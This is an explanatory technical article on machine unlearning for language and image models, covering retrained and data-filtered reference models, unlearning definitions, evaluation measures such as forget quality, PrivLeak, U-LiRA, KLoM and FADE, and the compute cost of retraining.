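# Retrained and data-filtered models as the standard for judging machine unlearning

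## What is a never-trained reference model, and why compare unlearning with one?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a machine-learning model that has already trained on them. Developers may want to do this because European privacy law gives people a right to demand the erasure of their personal data, or because authors and newspapers object to the use of their copyrighted text. Developers also sometimes find that a language model has learned things they didn't want it to learn. Removing a document's influence from a model is much harder than deleting the document from a disk, because training spreads that influence over millions or billions of numerical weights, where it mixes with the influence of all the other training data.

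Discarding the model and training a new one without the data always works. For a large model, this is too expensive to repeat for every complaint, so researchers have developed cheaper methods that adjust the existing model. These methods are meant to produce a model like the retrained one, which never saw the data and can therefore be used as a standard for judging them. A model used this way is called a reference model.

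### One author and 200 pages

Suppose a company trains a language model on a large collection of text, and a novelist asks the company to remove 200 pages of her writing. The whole collection is the training set, D. Her 200 pages are the forget set, F, and the rest of the collection is the retain set, R. The model the company already has is the original model. The company can apply an unlearning method to the original model to get an unlearned model, or run the same training procedure from the beginning on R alone to get a retrained model.

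The retrained model will probably still be able to answer a fair number of questions about the novelist. R may contain reviews of her book, an interview, or a fan's summary of the plot. A model trained on those can name her main character without having seen any of the 200 pages, so an unlearned model's ability to do the same is not a sign that unlearning failed. Liu (2024) makes the general point in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that a forgotten example may closely resemble examples that stay in the training data, so a model can still do well on it even after a perfect deletion.

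Training usually starts from random weights and takes the documents in random order, so two runs on the same R produce somewhat different models. The standard for comparison is therefore a probability distribution over retrained models rather than a single model, which makes the definitions of unlearning look more complicated than one might expect.

### How the standard developed

Cao and Yang named the process in 2015, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They worked with recommendation engines, spam filters and malware detectors, and privacy was only one of their concerns. An attacker who adds polluted samples to a malware detector's training data can keep it from detecting malware, and the detector then has to forget those samples quickly. With a real data set, retraining a JavaScript malware detector to forget one polluted sample took more than a day. Cao and Yang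 rebuilt the learning algorithm so that it depended only on a small number of running sums over the data. To forget a sample, they subtracted its contribution from each sum and recomputed the model, which took less than a second.

They judged whether the forgetting had worked by comparing the unlearned system with a retrained one. Their measure, "completeness", is the percentage of test inputs on which the two systems make the same prediction, whether or not it is correct. If both systems classify the same piece of malware as harmless, that counts as agreement. Three of their four systems reached 100%, and the spam filter reached 99.4%.

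For randomized algorithms, Cao and Yang accepted an unlearned system as complete if it was consistent with any one of the systems that retraining could have produced. This standard is a little lenient, because a method could pass even if it always produced a model that retraining yields only once in a million runs.

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, closed this gap. Their starting point was an email from the UK Biobank, a store of genetic and medical records from half a million people, telling researchers that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted anyone to use their data. Ginart and colleagues required the model after deletion to be equal *in distribution* to a model trained without the withdrawn record. Extended from one record to a whole forget set, this is the definition of **exact unlearning**:

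L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R), for every training set D and every forget set F inside it.

Here Θ′ is the unlearned model, Θ_R is a model produced by running the training procedure on the retain set R, and L(·) is the probability distribution over the models that each process can produce. For any property a model might have, such as being able to complete the first sentence of the novelist's third chapter, the unlearned model and a retrained model must be equally likely to have it.

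Retraining from scratch meets this definition trivially, so Ginart and colleagues treated deletion as a problem of computational efficiency. They also distinguished deletion from privacy in general. A learning algorithm that published its entire data set could support perfect deletion, because after a request it would publish the data set without the deleted record. The standard protects only the records that people have asked to remove.

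Ginart and colleagues worked out fast exact deletion for k-means, a simple method of sorting points into clusters. In an appendix they sketched a looser version, in which deletion can be at most a fixed factor more likely than retraining to produce any given group of models. It set no limit in the other direction, so deletion might never produce some models that retraining can, and anyone who found one could infer that it was freshly trained.

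A year later Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, made the limit run both ways. They borrowed the form from differential privacy, a guarantee that a model barely depends on any single training record. For every set S of possible models, **(ε, δ)-approximate unlearning** requires:

Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] + δ

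Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] is the probability that the unlearned model falls in S, and Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] is the same probability for a retrained model. e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) sets the factor by which the two probabilities may differ, which is 1 when ε = 0. Delta (δ) caps the chance that the limit set by ε does not hold. When both are zero, the definition becomes exact unlearning.

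For example, suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and 10% of retrained models can complete that first sentence of chapter three. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the definition requires that between about 8% and 12% of unlearned models can complete it too. An unlearning method that made the sentence impossible to produce would violate the definition, because the rate would fall below the lower limit.

An unlearned model's weights can be very close to those of a retrained model and still reveal that a deleted example was used in training. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear model in which each training example affects exactly one weight, and that weight is zero unless the example was present. If a removal method shrinks the weight almost to zero, the model is very near the retrained one, but anyone who looks at the weight can still tell that the example was there. Guo and colleagues therefore add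 enough random noise during training to hide whatever trace the removal step leaves, and they proved that this works for linear classifiers. Liu notes that many guarantees of this type cover only convex models, in which training can't get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the best solution, and large language models aren't convex.

The (ε, δ) form is one choice among many. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) give a general version that uses some measure of distance between distributions, Dist, and a tolerance, τ, and requires that Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ. The distance may compare weights, or it may compare behaviour on a given set of prompts, in which case statistical tests are used. In every version, the baseline is the retrained model. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for work that aims at this baseline. Retrain equivalence is the goal of behaving like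 the retrained model within a stated tolerance.

### What the common methods do

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model's log-likelihood loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, and its loss on a text is the average over the text's tokens. The loss is measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0 nats. Each extra nat means the probability is lower by a factor of about 2.7. Ordinary training lowers this loss step by step.

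Gradient ascent runs the same procedure backwards on the forget set, changing the weights to raise the loss on the 200 pages. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of what the model should not produce and lowers their probability relative to what the original model gave them. The push weakens as the probability falls. When the input is on the target topic, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, towards a random vector, so that the later layers receive little usable information.

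None of these procedures uses information about the retrained model. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the 200 pages past the level a retrained model would show, and continues until someone stops it.

### Why a low score proves little

The usual way to check an unlearned model is to ask it questions about the forgotten material and count a lower score as better. In the novelist's case, again with invented numbers, the original model scores 0.85 on questions about her 200 pages. The retrained model scores 0.30, because it can still draw on the reviews and the interview and make sensible guesses. One unlearned model refuses every question and scores 0, while another scores 0.32. The refusing model has the lower score, but if the aim is to behave as though the pages had never been in the training data, the target is the retrained model's score, which the refusing model misses by 0.30 and the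 other by only 0.02.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured something very similar in *MUSE*. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model released before a set of BBC articles appeared. They trained one copy on all the articles and another on only the retain set, then applied eight unlearning methods to the first copy. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how much the wording of the model's answers overlaps with that of the correct answers.

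| Model | Questions on the forget set | Questions on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set | 31.0 | 27.3 |

Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO scored a perfect zero on the forgotten articles by wrecking the model, which could no longer answer anything about the other articles either. The method in the last row came closest of all eight to the retrained model's forget score, yet it lost half of its score on material that nobody had asked to remove. Matching the retrained model on one measure can therefore be as misleading as a low forget score.

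Lee and colleagues nonetheless marked lower forget scores as better in their benchmark, though they compared with the retrained model when testing for privacy leaks. Yoon and colleagues object to treating lower scores as better because, as the novelist's case illustrates, a retrained model may well give partly correct answers, so refusing every question makes an unlearned model less like the retrained one.

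Unlearning too much can also cause harm. If a model answers questions about a hundred novelists but gives no answer about another, a user can guess that this novelist complained. Lee and colleagues call this kind of failure over-unlearning, and they detect it when the loss on the forgotten text is abnormally high.

A model can also get a low score while the data it was meant to forget still influences it heavily. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on mathematical solutions without permission and must now remove them. The model can refuse to answer every question in that data set and still solve new problems with the skill it acquired there. Under the retraining standard, it may keep that skill only if a model trained without those solutions would have had it.

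### When nobody has a list

The discussion so far assumes that someone can say exactly which data to remove. Liu distinguishes two motives for unlearning, and only the first fits this assumption well. In what he calls access revocation, an owner wants specific data removed, as the novelist does. In model correction, the developer wants the model to lack something, perhaps a bias or a dangerous ability, and it may be impossible to list the responsible documents. Liu points out that even a plain fact, such as who the US president is, is scattered over news articles, books and casual messages. Without a forget set, the developer can't define a retain set or retrain a model on it for comparison.

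The available substitute is a filtered model. The developer runs an automatic filter over the corpus, removes whatever it flags as on-topic, and trains a model from scratch on the rest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, filtering out text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect keywords, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder filter, used in the last phase of training, passed such documents to a trained classifier for a second check. They also trained a model with the same architecture on the whole corpus, and they offer the set of models as a test-bed for unlearning methods.

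The filtered model is nearly the same as a retrained model whose forget set is the flagged documents, except that the list of documents is now a guess about what belongs to the topic. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little, so they lost harmless biology, and any relevant document that the keywords missed stayed in. An unlearned model may therefore differ from the filtered one because the unlearning method failed or because the filter was crude. For some requests, even a crude reference is hard to get. Liu doubts that there are language models trained without Wikipedia, and he asks how a model without the relevant data should describe Joe Biden, if not as a politician. Several answers are equally plausible, and each would give a different distance between the unlearned model and the reference.

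Filtered models have become important mainly because much of what is called unlearning is suppression, in which the model stops showing knowledge that its weights still hold. Yoon and colleagues point to experiments in which a little further training, or just storing the weights at lower numerical precision, restored supposedly forgotten information. Recovery through further training is called relearning, and the amount of training needed to reach a stated level is the model's resistance. Relearning alone does not prove suppression, since any model, including the retrained one, will learn the novelist's 200 pages if someone trains it on them. Researchers therefore need to compare how much sooner the unlearned model learns them than the retrained model does.

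## How is closeness to a retrained model measured?

The (ε, δ) definition applies to every possible set of models, so nobody can check it directly for a large network. A direct check would compare two distributions over billions of weights, and every sample from the retrained distribution would require a full training run. Comparing the weights of one unlearned model with those of one retrained model reveals little, for two reasons that Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) give in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*. A network can compute the same function with its neurons in a different order, so two models can have very different weights and identical behaviour. It is also unclear how small a distance would be small enough.

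Most researchers therefore compare the models' behaviour. They give the same inputs to an unlearned model and a retrained one, record a number for each input, and measure how much the two sets differ.

### Forget quality

The best-known measure of this kind comes from Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), who introduced the benchmark *TOFU*. They used GPT-4 to create 200 fictional authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They then fine-tuned language models on all 4,000 pairs and tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, the models can't have learned about them anywhere else. The reference is a model fine-tuned only on the other authors.

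For each question q about a forgotten author, GPT-4 also wrote a paraphrase ã of the correct answer and five wrong answers â with nearly the same wording. The **truth ratio** compares how probable the model finds the wrong answers and the right one:

R_truth = [ (1/5) · Σ P(â | q)^(1/|â|) ] / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

P(a | q) is the probability the model gives to answer a after question q, and |a| is the number of tokens in the answer. The exponent turns the probability of the whole answer into a typical probability per token, so long answers don't look improbable just because they are long. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because training on the original wording may have inflated its probability.

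One question is about the genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong ones is romance. With invented numbers, the original model might give the right answer a probability of 0.8 per token and the wrong ones 0.2 on average, for a ratio of 0.25. A retrained model was not trained on this fact, so it might give the right answer 0.40 and the wrong ones 0.38 on average, for a ratio of 0.95.

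With 20 forgotten authors, each model produces 400 truth ratios. Maini and colleagues compare the two collections with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which depends on the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

D = max over x of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|

F_U(x) is the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are no greater than x, and F_R(x) is the same share for the retrained model. The test converts D into a p-value, called **forget quality**, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. With n questions per model, Maini and colleagues' formula works out to p ≈ 2·exp(−nD²). The original model, before any unlearning, scored about 10⁻¹⁹ on the 20-author forget set. Pairs of models that had never seen the questions scored between 0.77 and 0.99.

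A high p-value means that the test did not detect a difference, which doesn't show that there is none. The result depends heavily on the number of questions. A gap of D = 0.3 gives a p-value of about 0.05 with 40 questions and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ with 400. Scores on the 2-author and 20-author tasks are not comparable because the smaller task is much easier to pass. The test also doesn't account for which question each ratio came from. A model that retained one author perfectly and had unlearned another too much could, in principle, produce the right overall distribution of ratios.

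A low p-value also does not prove that the model retains information about the forgotten authors. Maini and colleagues ran the test on the pretrained model, before any fine-tuning on the invented authors, and expected it to pass because it had never been trained on the forget set. Its p-value was 0.17 on the 2-author task, but 0.03 on the 10-author task and 0.003 on the 20-author task, both below the usual threshold of 0.05. This model had not been trained on the retained authors either, so it may have failed those two tasks simply because it had not learned the style of the answers.

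Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers, and so get a good score. They therefore report forget quality together with "model utility", the harmonic mean of nine scores on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. Because the mean is harmonic, one score near zero pulls it down.

None of the four simple methods tested did well on both forget quality and usefulness. When a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had to forget two authors, forget quality never rose above 0.01. On the larger forget sets, some versions of the model reached high forget quality, but by then they had become useless. Five months later, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the 2-author task, out of a maximum of 1.

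### Membership inference and PrivLeak

A person who wants their data removed may care less about whether the model can answer questions than about whether anyone can tell that it trained on the data. Membership inference attacks try to determine this, usually from the model's loss, which is lower on text it trained on.

In their benchmark MUSE, Lee and colleagues use an attack that looks only at the tokens in a text that the model found least probable. A text from the training set should contain few surprises. They run it on the forget set and on similar "held-out" articles that no model trained on. The result is an AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen forget-set article looks *less* familiar to the model than a randomly chosen held-out one. For a model that never saw either group it should be about 0.5. They then compare the unlearned model with the retrained one:

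PrivLeak = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

On the BBC articles, the retrained model had an AUC of 0.47. Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set had a PrivLeak of +108%, which implies an AUC of about 0.98, since (0.98 − 0.47) / 0.47 is roughly 1.08. The forgotten articles scored as less familiar than articles the model had never been trained on, so an attacker could pick them out. When Lee and colleagues instead combined gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting away from the original model on the retain set, PrivLeak was −96%, which implies an AUC of about 0.02, since (0.02 − 0.47) / 0.47 is roughly −0.96. This model failed in the opposite direction, because the forgotten articles still scored as almost as familiar as they had before unlearning.

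| Model | PrivLeak | AUC implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8% | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent plus drift penalty | −96.1% | 0.02 |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.47 |
| Gradient ascent | +5.2% | 0.49 |
| NPO | +24.4% | 0.58 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on the retain set | +108.1% | 0.98 |

Lee and colleagues accept scores between −5% and +5%. All eight of their methods fell outside this range on the news articles, although plain gradient ascent only just missed it. Coming close was not much of an achievement, because the method had wrecked the model. If a model assigns equally low probability to all text, those probabilities can't be used to identify the text it was trained on.

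The narrow range also makes the result depend heavily on one retrained model. Suppose an unlearned model had an AUC of 0.5, meaning the attack did no better than chance. Its PrivLeak would be (0.50 − 0.47) / 0.47, or +6.4%, and it would fail. If the retrained model's AUC is 0.47 partly because of random variation in its training run, the unlearned model would fail because of that variation.

### One attacker for each example

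The attack in MUSE applies the same rule to every text. Hayes and colleagues call such attacks *population* attacks, and argue that they make unlearning look safer than it is. A single rule can't account for some examples being much easier to learn than others. A classifier may be very confident about a typical photograph of a dog that it never trained on, but it would be that confident about a strange photograph only if it had trained on it.

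Their alternative, U-LiRA, builds a separate attacker for each example. For one photograph, it works like this:

1. Train many models on data that include the photograph, and then unlearn it from each of them. Record the probability p that each model gives to the correct label, rescaled as φ = ln(p / (1 − p)).
2. Record the same quantity for many models that never trained on the photograph.
3. Fit a bell curve to each group. Call their means μ₁ and μ₀ and their standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀.
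4. Take the model under attack, observe its value o, and compute the probability that it once trained on the photograph:

P(unlearned | o) = N(o; μ₁, σ₁²) / [ N(o; μ₁, σ₁²) + N(o; μ₀, σ₀²) ]

N(o; μ, σ²) is the height of the bell curve at o. With perfect unlearning, the two curves coincide and the formula always gives 1/2. Suppose that models that never saw a strange photograph average −1 on it, models that unlearned it average +1, and both standard deviations are 1. If the model under attack has a value of 1.5, the formula gives a 95% probability that it unlearned the photograph. That value corresponds to 82% confidence in the correct label, which would be ordinary for a typical photograph of a dog.

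Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. They ran each unlearning algorithm on 40 different forget sets per classifier, with 200 images in each set. This produced 10,240 unlearned models per algorithm. They used half to build the attackers and half as targets. Before any unlearning, both the population attack and U-LiRA guessed correctly more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best algorithms, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which is close to chance. A researcher who used only this attack would conclude that the algorithms protected people's data well. U-LiRA nearly always outperformed the population attack, and it reduced or eliminated the apparent protection on both image classifiers and a language model.

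The average also hid differences between examples. Several algorithms made some forgotten images harder to identify and others easier. The two best algorithms increased leakage for more than half of the training images that nobody had asked to remove. The classifiers were small and reached only 73% accuracy on new images, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models, but the argument for tailoring the attack to each example doesn't depend on them.

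### Distances between output distributions

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attribute-to-Delete* that an unlearning algorithm that turned every classifier into a random guesser would pass U-LiRA. To save computation, Hayes and colleagues took both of their groups from models that had been through unlearning. The models that "never saw" a photograph had unlearned other photographs instead. If unlearning ruins all the models equally, the attacker cannot tell the two groups apart. Hayes and colleagues filtered out failed unlearning runs, but U-LiRA itself would not have detected the problem.

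Georgiev and colleagues compare directly with retrained models. They use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Suppose a retrained model has not learned where the novelist was born, and answers London half the time and Dublin half the time. An unlearned model answers London 90% of the time and Dublin 10%. With the retrained model as P and the unlearned model as Q, the KL divergence is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), which is 0.51 nats. With the models swapped, it is 0.37 nats. The two values differ because the divergence weights each answer by how often P gives it. If Q never gives an answer that P sometimes gives, the divergence is infinite.

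Their measure, the KL divergence of margins or **KLoM**, applies this to one input at a time. The margin is a number for how strongly a classifier prefers the correct label to the others. For an input x:

KLoM(x) = D_KL( margins of the reference models on x ‖ margins of the unlearned models on x )

If both groups of margins follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, KLoM equals (μ_R − μ_U)² / (2σ²), where μ_R and μ_U are the mean margins of the retrained and unlearned models. A gap of 1 between the means gives a KLoM of 0.5 when σ is 1, and 12.5 when σ is 0.2. The same gap gives a higher KLoM on an input where retrained models agree closely with each other, which is sensible because the gap is much stronger evidence there that the unlearning went wrong.

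Georgiev and colleagues normally use retrained models as the reference, but the definition allows any useful model that did not depend on the forget set, including one trained by a different procedure. They tested image classifiers with 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models per method. They evaluated them on the forget set, the retain set and new images, and reported the 95th percentile as well as the average so that the average would not hide a few badly handled images. Earlier methods based on gradient ascent or further training often scored worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged.

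Georgiev and colleagues trace much of this to what they call missing targets. Unlearning should stop for each image when the model's loss on it matches a retrained model's, but that loss differs from image to image and the developer doesn't know it. When they followed individual images through an unlearning algorithm called SCRUB, the model came closest to the retrained models at different times for different images and then often moved away, so no single stopping time was right for all of them. This also explains why a population average can look good while the U-LiRA attack succeeds on individual images.

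### Retraining noise

All these comparisons have to allow for **retraining noise**, the difference between two models retrained on the same data with different random draws. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained three models on TOFU without 20 of its authors, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. They asked each model what the father of one of the missing authors does for a living. The first model gave a probability of about 30% to the answer that he is a professional videographer, the second gave it 6% and the third 0.2%. All three gave probabilities between 15% and 41% to the answer that he is a respected dermatologist in Taipei.

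An unlearned model that gave the videographer answer a probability of 1% would be well within this spread, but that probability would look like a large error if the developer had trained only the first reference model. After NPO, the probability of the same answer was about one in 80 billion, which is too low for noise to explain.

A fair test therefore needs several retrained models, and the distance between two of them is the natural baseline for judging the distance to an unlearned model. It also needs several unlearned models, because a method that always produces the same model fails the distributional definition, even if that model is typical of retrained ones. Maini and colleagues considered a procedure from a 2023 unlearning competition that needed more than 500 copies of the model, but they judged that it required too much computation for language models, so forget quality uses a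 single reference model.

Researchers do often repeat the unlearning step with different seeds, but they start each time from the same original model. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) show what this leaves out in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*. Let Z be a score, such as the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set, and let S be the seed used to train the original model. The total variance splits into two parts:

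Var(Z) = Var( E[Z | S] ) + E[ Var(Z | S) ]

The variation has two parts, one between different original models and one between unlearning runs that start from the same original model. Repeating only the unlearning step estimates only the second part.

Testing from only one original model is most misleading for deterministic methods, which always give the same result from the same starting model. For example, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set, then has a measured variance of zero and looks perfectly reliable. Lanyon and colleagues compared 11 unlearning runs from one original model with runs from 11 separately trained ones, on three image classification tasks. The scores of SSD and a variant of it were among the most sensitive to the training seed.

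Lanyon and colleagues did not measure how often this changes the ranking of methods, but it clearly can. Suppose the retrained models score 0% on the forget set. SSD scores 1% from one original model and 20% from another, while a rival always scores about 10%. A researcher would rank SSD above the rival after starting from the first model, but below it after starting from the second. Repeating the unlearning step a hundred times from the same original model wouldn't reveal the problem. Their study has a similar limit, because it compares only one single-seed evaluation with one multi-seed evaluation per data set. It also covers only image classifiers.

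### Fixed answers and sampled answers

Cho and colleagues' more basic objection is that forget quality depends on a short list of prewritten answers, and a different list can change the result. They used gradient ascent to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model forget two TOFU authors. They report the logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is the best possible score and lower scores are worse. The score improved from −20.73 before unlearning to −5.03 afterwards, but fell to −31.05 when they replaced the paraphrased answers with the original ones. The unlearned model still repeated original answers word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

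Even a score of −5.03 is far below the 0.05 threshold, so a researcher who used forget quality as a pass-or-fail test would still have rejected the model. The example shows that the score can improve a great deal without much forgetting, but not that a model can pass the test while retaining what it was meant to forget.

On the 20-author task, a method called inverted hinge loss came close to the ideal in both forget quality and model utility. But when Cho and colleagues asked the resulting model about the father of an author it was supposed to forget, it repeated the word "the" over and over. Maini and colleagues had expected low utility to expose models that produce gibberish, but utility is measured only on material the model should keep. A model that produces gibberish only about the forgotten authors can therefore score well on both measures.

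Their remedy is a measure called FADE, which replaces the fixed answers with answers sampled from the models themselves. For a prompt c, with p_R for the retrained model's probabilities and p_U for the unlearned model's:

FADE = E_{x ~ p_R}[ ln( p_R(x | c) / p_U(x | c) ) ] + E_{x ~ p_U}[ ln( p_U(x | c) / p_R(x | c) ) ]

FADE is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. In the London and Dublin example, it is 0.51 + 0.37 = 0.88. The first term is large when the unlearned model has lost answers that a retrained model would give, and the second is large when the unlearned model gives answers that a retrained model wouldn't. Cho and colleagues estimate each term from 100 sampled answers per question. They also compute FADE between retrained models with different seeds, as a realistic lower limit.

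None of the five language-model methods tested came near this limit on TOFU. NPO and a related method levelled off far above it. Gradient ascent, with or without training on the retain set, moved the model further from the retrained one the longer it ran.

The results for image generators were similar. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from text, on images in 50 artistic styles, then applied four methods to make it forget Van Gogh's style. The usual test is whether a separate classifier still recognises the style in the model's pictures.

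| Model | Images not recognised as Van Gogh | FADE (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 108.2 |
| Retrained, against another seed | 99% | 1.9 |
| EDiff | 98% | 327.8 |
| ESD | 100% | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 26% | 216.9 |
| SHS | 88% | 149.2 |

EDiff and ESD did as well as retraining according to the classifier, but on FADE every method scored worse than leaving the model unchanged. The pictures help explain the disagreement. When Cho and colleagues prompted retrained models for a Van Gogh, the models used another recognisable style, with similar brown and blue wavy patterns across seeds. EDiff and ESD produced pictures with almost no style, which reveals what the developer removed, just as silence about a single novelist would.

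FADE uses logarithms, so it is very sensitive to answers that one of the models would almost never give. In one of the TOFU examples, an unlearned model replied that its understanding didn't cover the subject. The retrained model assigns this reply such a low probability that it alone contributes about 62 nats. The original model can easily score as closer to the retrained model while still revealing the forgotten fact. This is the correct result if the aim is retrain equivalence, but a novelist who only wants the model to stop discussing her book would surely prefer the refusal. For images, FADE is also approximate, because Cho and colleagues can't compute the exact probability of a picture and instead estimate the difference from how well each model removes noise from it.

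More importantly, FADE does not fix the answers in advance, but someone still has to choose the prompts. Knowledge that comes out only under a different phrasing will not affect the score.

When measures disagree this much, it makes sense to test them. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) tests 12 of them using small Llama models whose training history is known. A measure counts as faithful if it separates models that have the target knowledge from models that don't. To count as robust, its score must not show supposedly forgotten knowledge returning after harmless changes, such as storing the weights at lower precision. The score must also recover no faster under relearning than it does for a retrained model.

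### Internal representations and the indistinguishability game

Two models can give the same answers and still differ inside, so some researchers compare activations as well as outputs. Activations have the same difficulty as weights, in that a different order of neurons changes them without changing what the model does. A standard solution is to compare relationships between texts. Run n texts through both models and put the activations from a chosen layer into two tables, X and Y, with one row per text and each column shifted to have a mean of zero. Linear centred kernel alignment is then:

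CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value runs from 0 to 1 and is high when texts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. It doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. Two retrained models also differ to some extent, so a low value on the forgotten material is hard to interpret without the same baseline of several seeds used to compare outputs.

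Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*. They don't choose any particular feature to compare, and leave that choice to an adversary. The idea comes from cryptography, where a cipher counts as secure if no efficient attacker can tell apart the encryptions of two messages. In their version, the adversary receives a model that is either unlearned or retrained, and has to guess which. The adversary also has the original model, the full data set, the forget set and both algorithms. A method achieves "computational unlearning" if every efficient adversary satisfies:

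Pr[correct guess] ≤ 1/2 + negl(λ)

λ is a size parameter, and negl(λ) stands for a quantity that shrinks towards zero faster than one divided by any power of λ. In the black-box version of the game the adversary can only query the model. In the white-box version the adversary can also inspect the weights, so a difference in the internal representations would be enough to lose.

Brimhall and colleagues tested four unlearning methods, including SSD and one with a mathematical certificate, on CIFAR-10 classifiers. They built one adversary from membership inference scores and another from KL divergence, and could distinguish the unlearned models from retrained ones for all four methods.

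They also prove that a deterministic method can win the game only by producing exactly the model that retraining would produce. In the white-box version, this is because the adversary has the original model and the unlearning algorithm, so they can run the algorithm and check whether the result matches the model they are given. A retrained model would almost certainly not match, because its training involved random choices. SSD is deterministic, so it fails no matter how little the removed data still influence the model it produces.

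How much this matters depends on who the adversary is. An ordinary chatbot user has neither the original model nor the training data, so they can't carry out this check. But if a company has published its model's weights and later releases an unlearned version, anyone can get both models, and the game becomes much more realistic.

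## What does a reference model cost, and what can stand in for it?

Every measure in the last section needs at least one retrained model, and a fair test needs several. Hayes and colleagues could train 256 image classifiers because each one was small. Language models take far more compute to train, so researchers often use a substitute that takes less compute or do without a reference model.

### The price of one training run

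Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The usual estimate of the total is:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model, and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

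O'Brien and colleagues trained each 6.86-billion-parameter model in *Deep Ignorance* on 550 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹), or about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. The measured figure was higher, at 3.14 × 10²² FLOP, mainly because they saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. Training each model took about 15,600 hours on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, or five days on 128 of them.

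At a rental price of about $2 per H100-hour, one such model would cost around $31,000. The contract for all the project's pretraining runs cost $476,000, which a well-funded research group can afford.

A frontier model costs far more to train. Epoch AI, the research organisation whose rental price is used above, estimated in September 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 had taken 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It puts the compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 22,000 times the formula's figure for a *Deep Ignorance* model, and in 2026 it still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. These figures are quite uncertain because they rest on vague public statements by xAI, and later models whose developers published nothing may have cost more.

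Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, give costs for two smaller sizes of model, which they trained on A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble, small | 1.2 billion | 100 billion | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 1,130 (A100) |
| Hubble, large | 8.3 billion | 100 billion | 5.0 × 10²¹ | 7,620 (A100) |
| Deep Ignorance | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 15,600 (H100) |
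| Grok 4 (estimate) | not public | not public | 5 × 10²⁶ | 246 million (H100) |

### One reference per request and per seed

A retrained model is the right reference for only one forget set. If a second novelist asks a company to remove her book, the company needs another retrained model to check the removal. It also needs to retrain with several seeds for each request, to measure retraining noise, and to train several original models, because an unlearning method can work well on one and badly on another. N separate requests, with K seeds for the original model and for each retrained model, require K · (N + 1) training runs.

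Ten requests with five seeds each bring the total to 55 training runs. At the prices above, these would cost about $1.7 million for models the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* and $27 billion for models like Grok 4.

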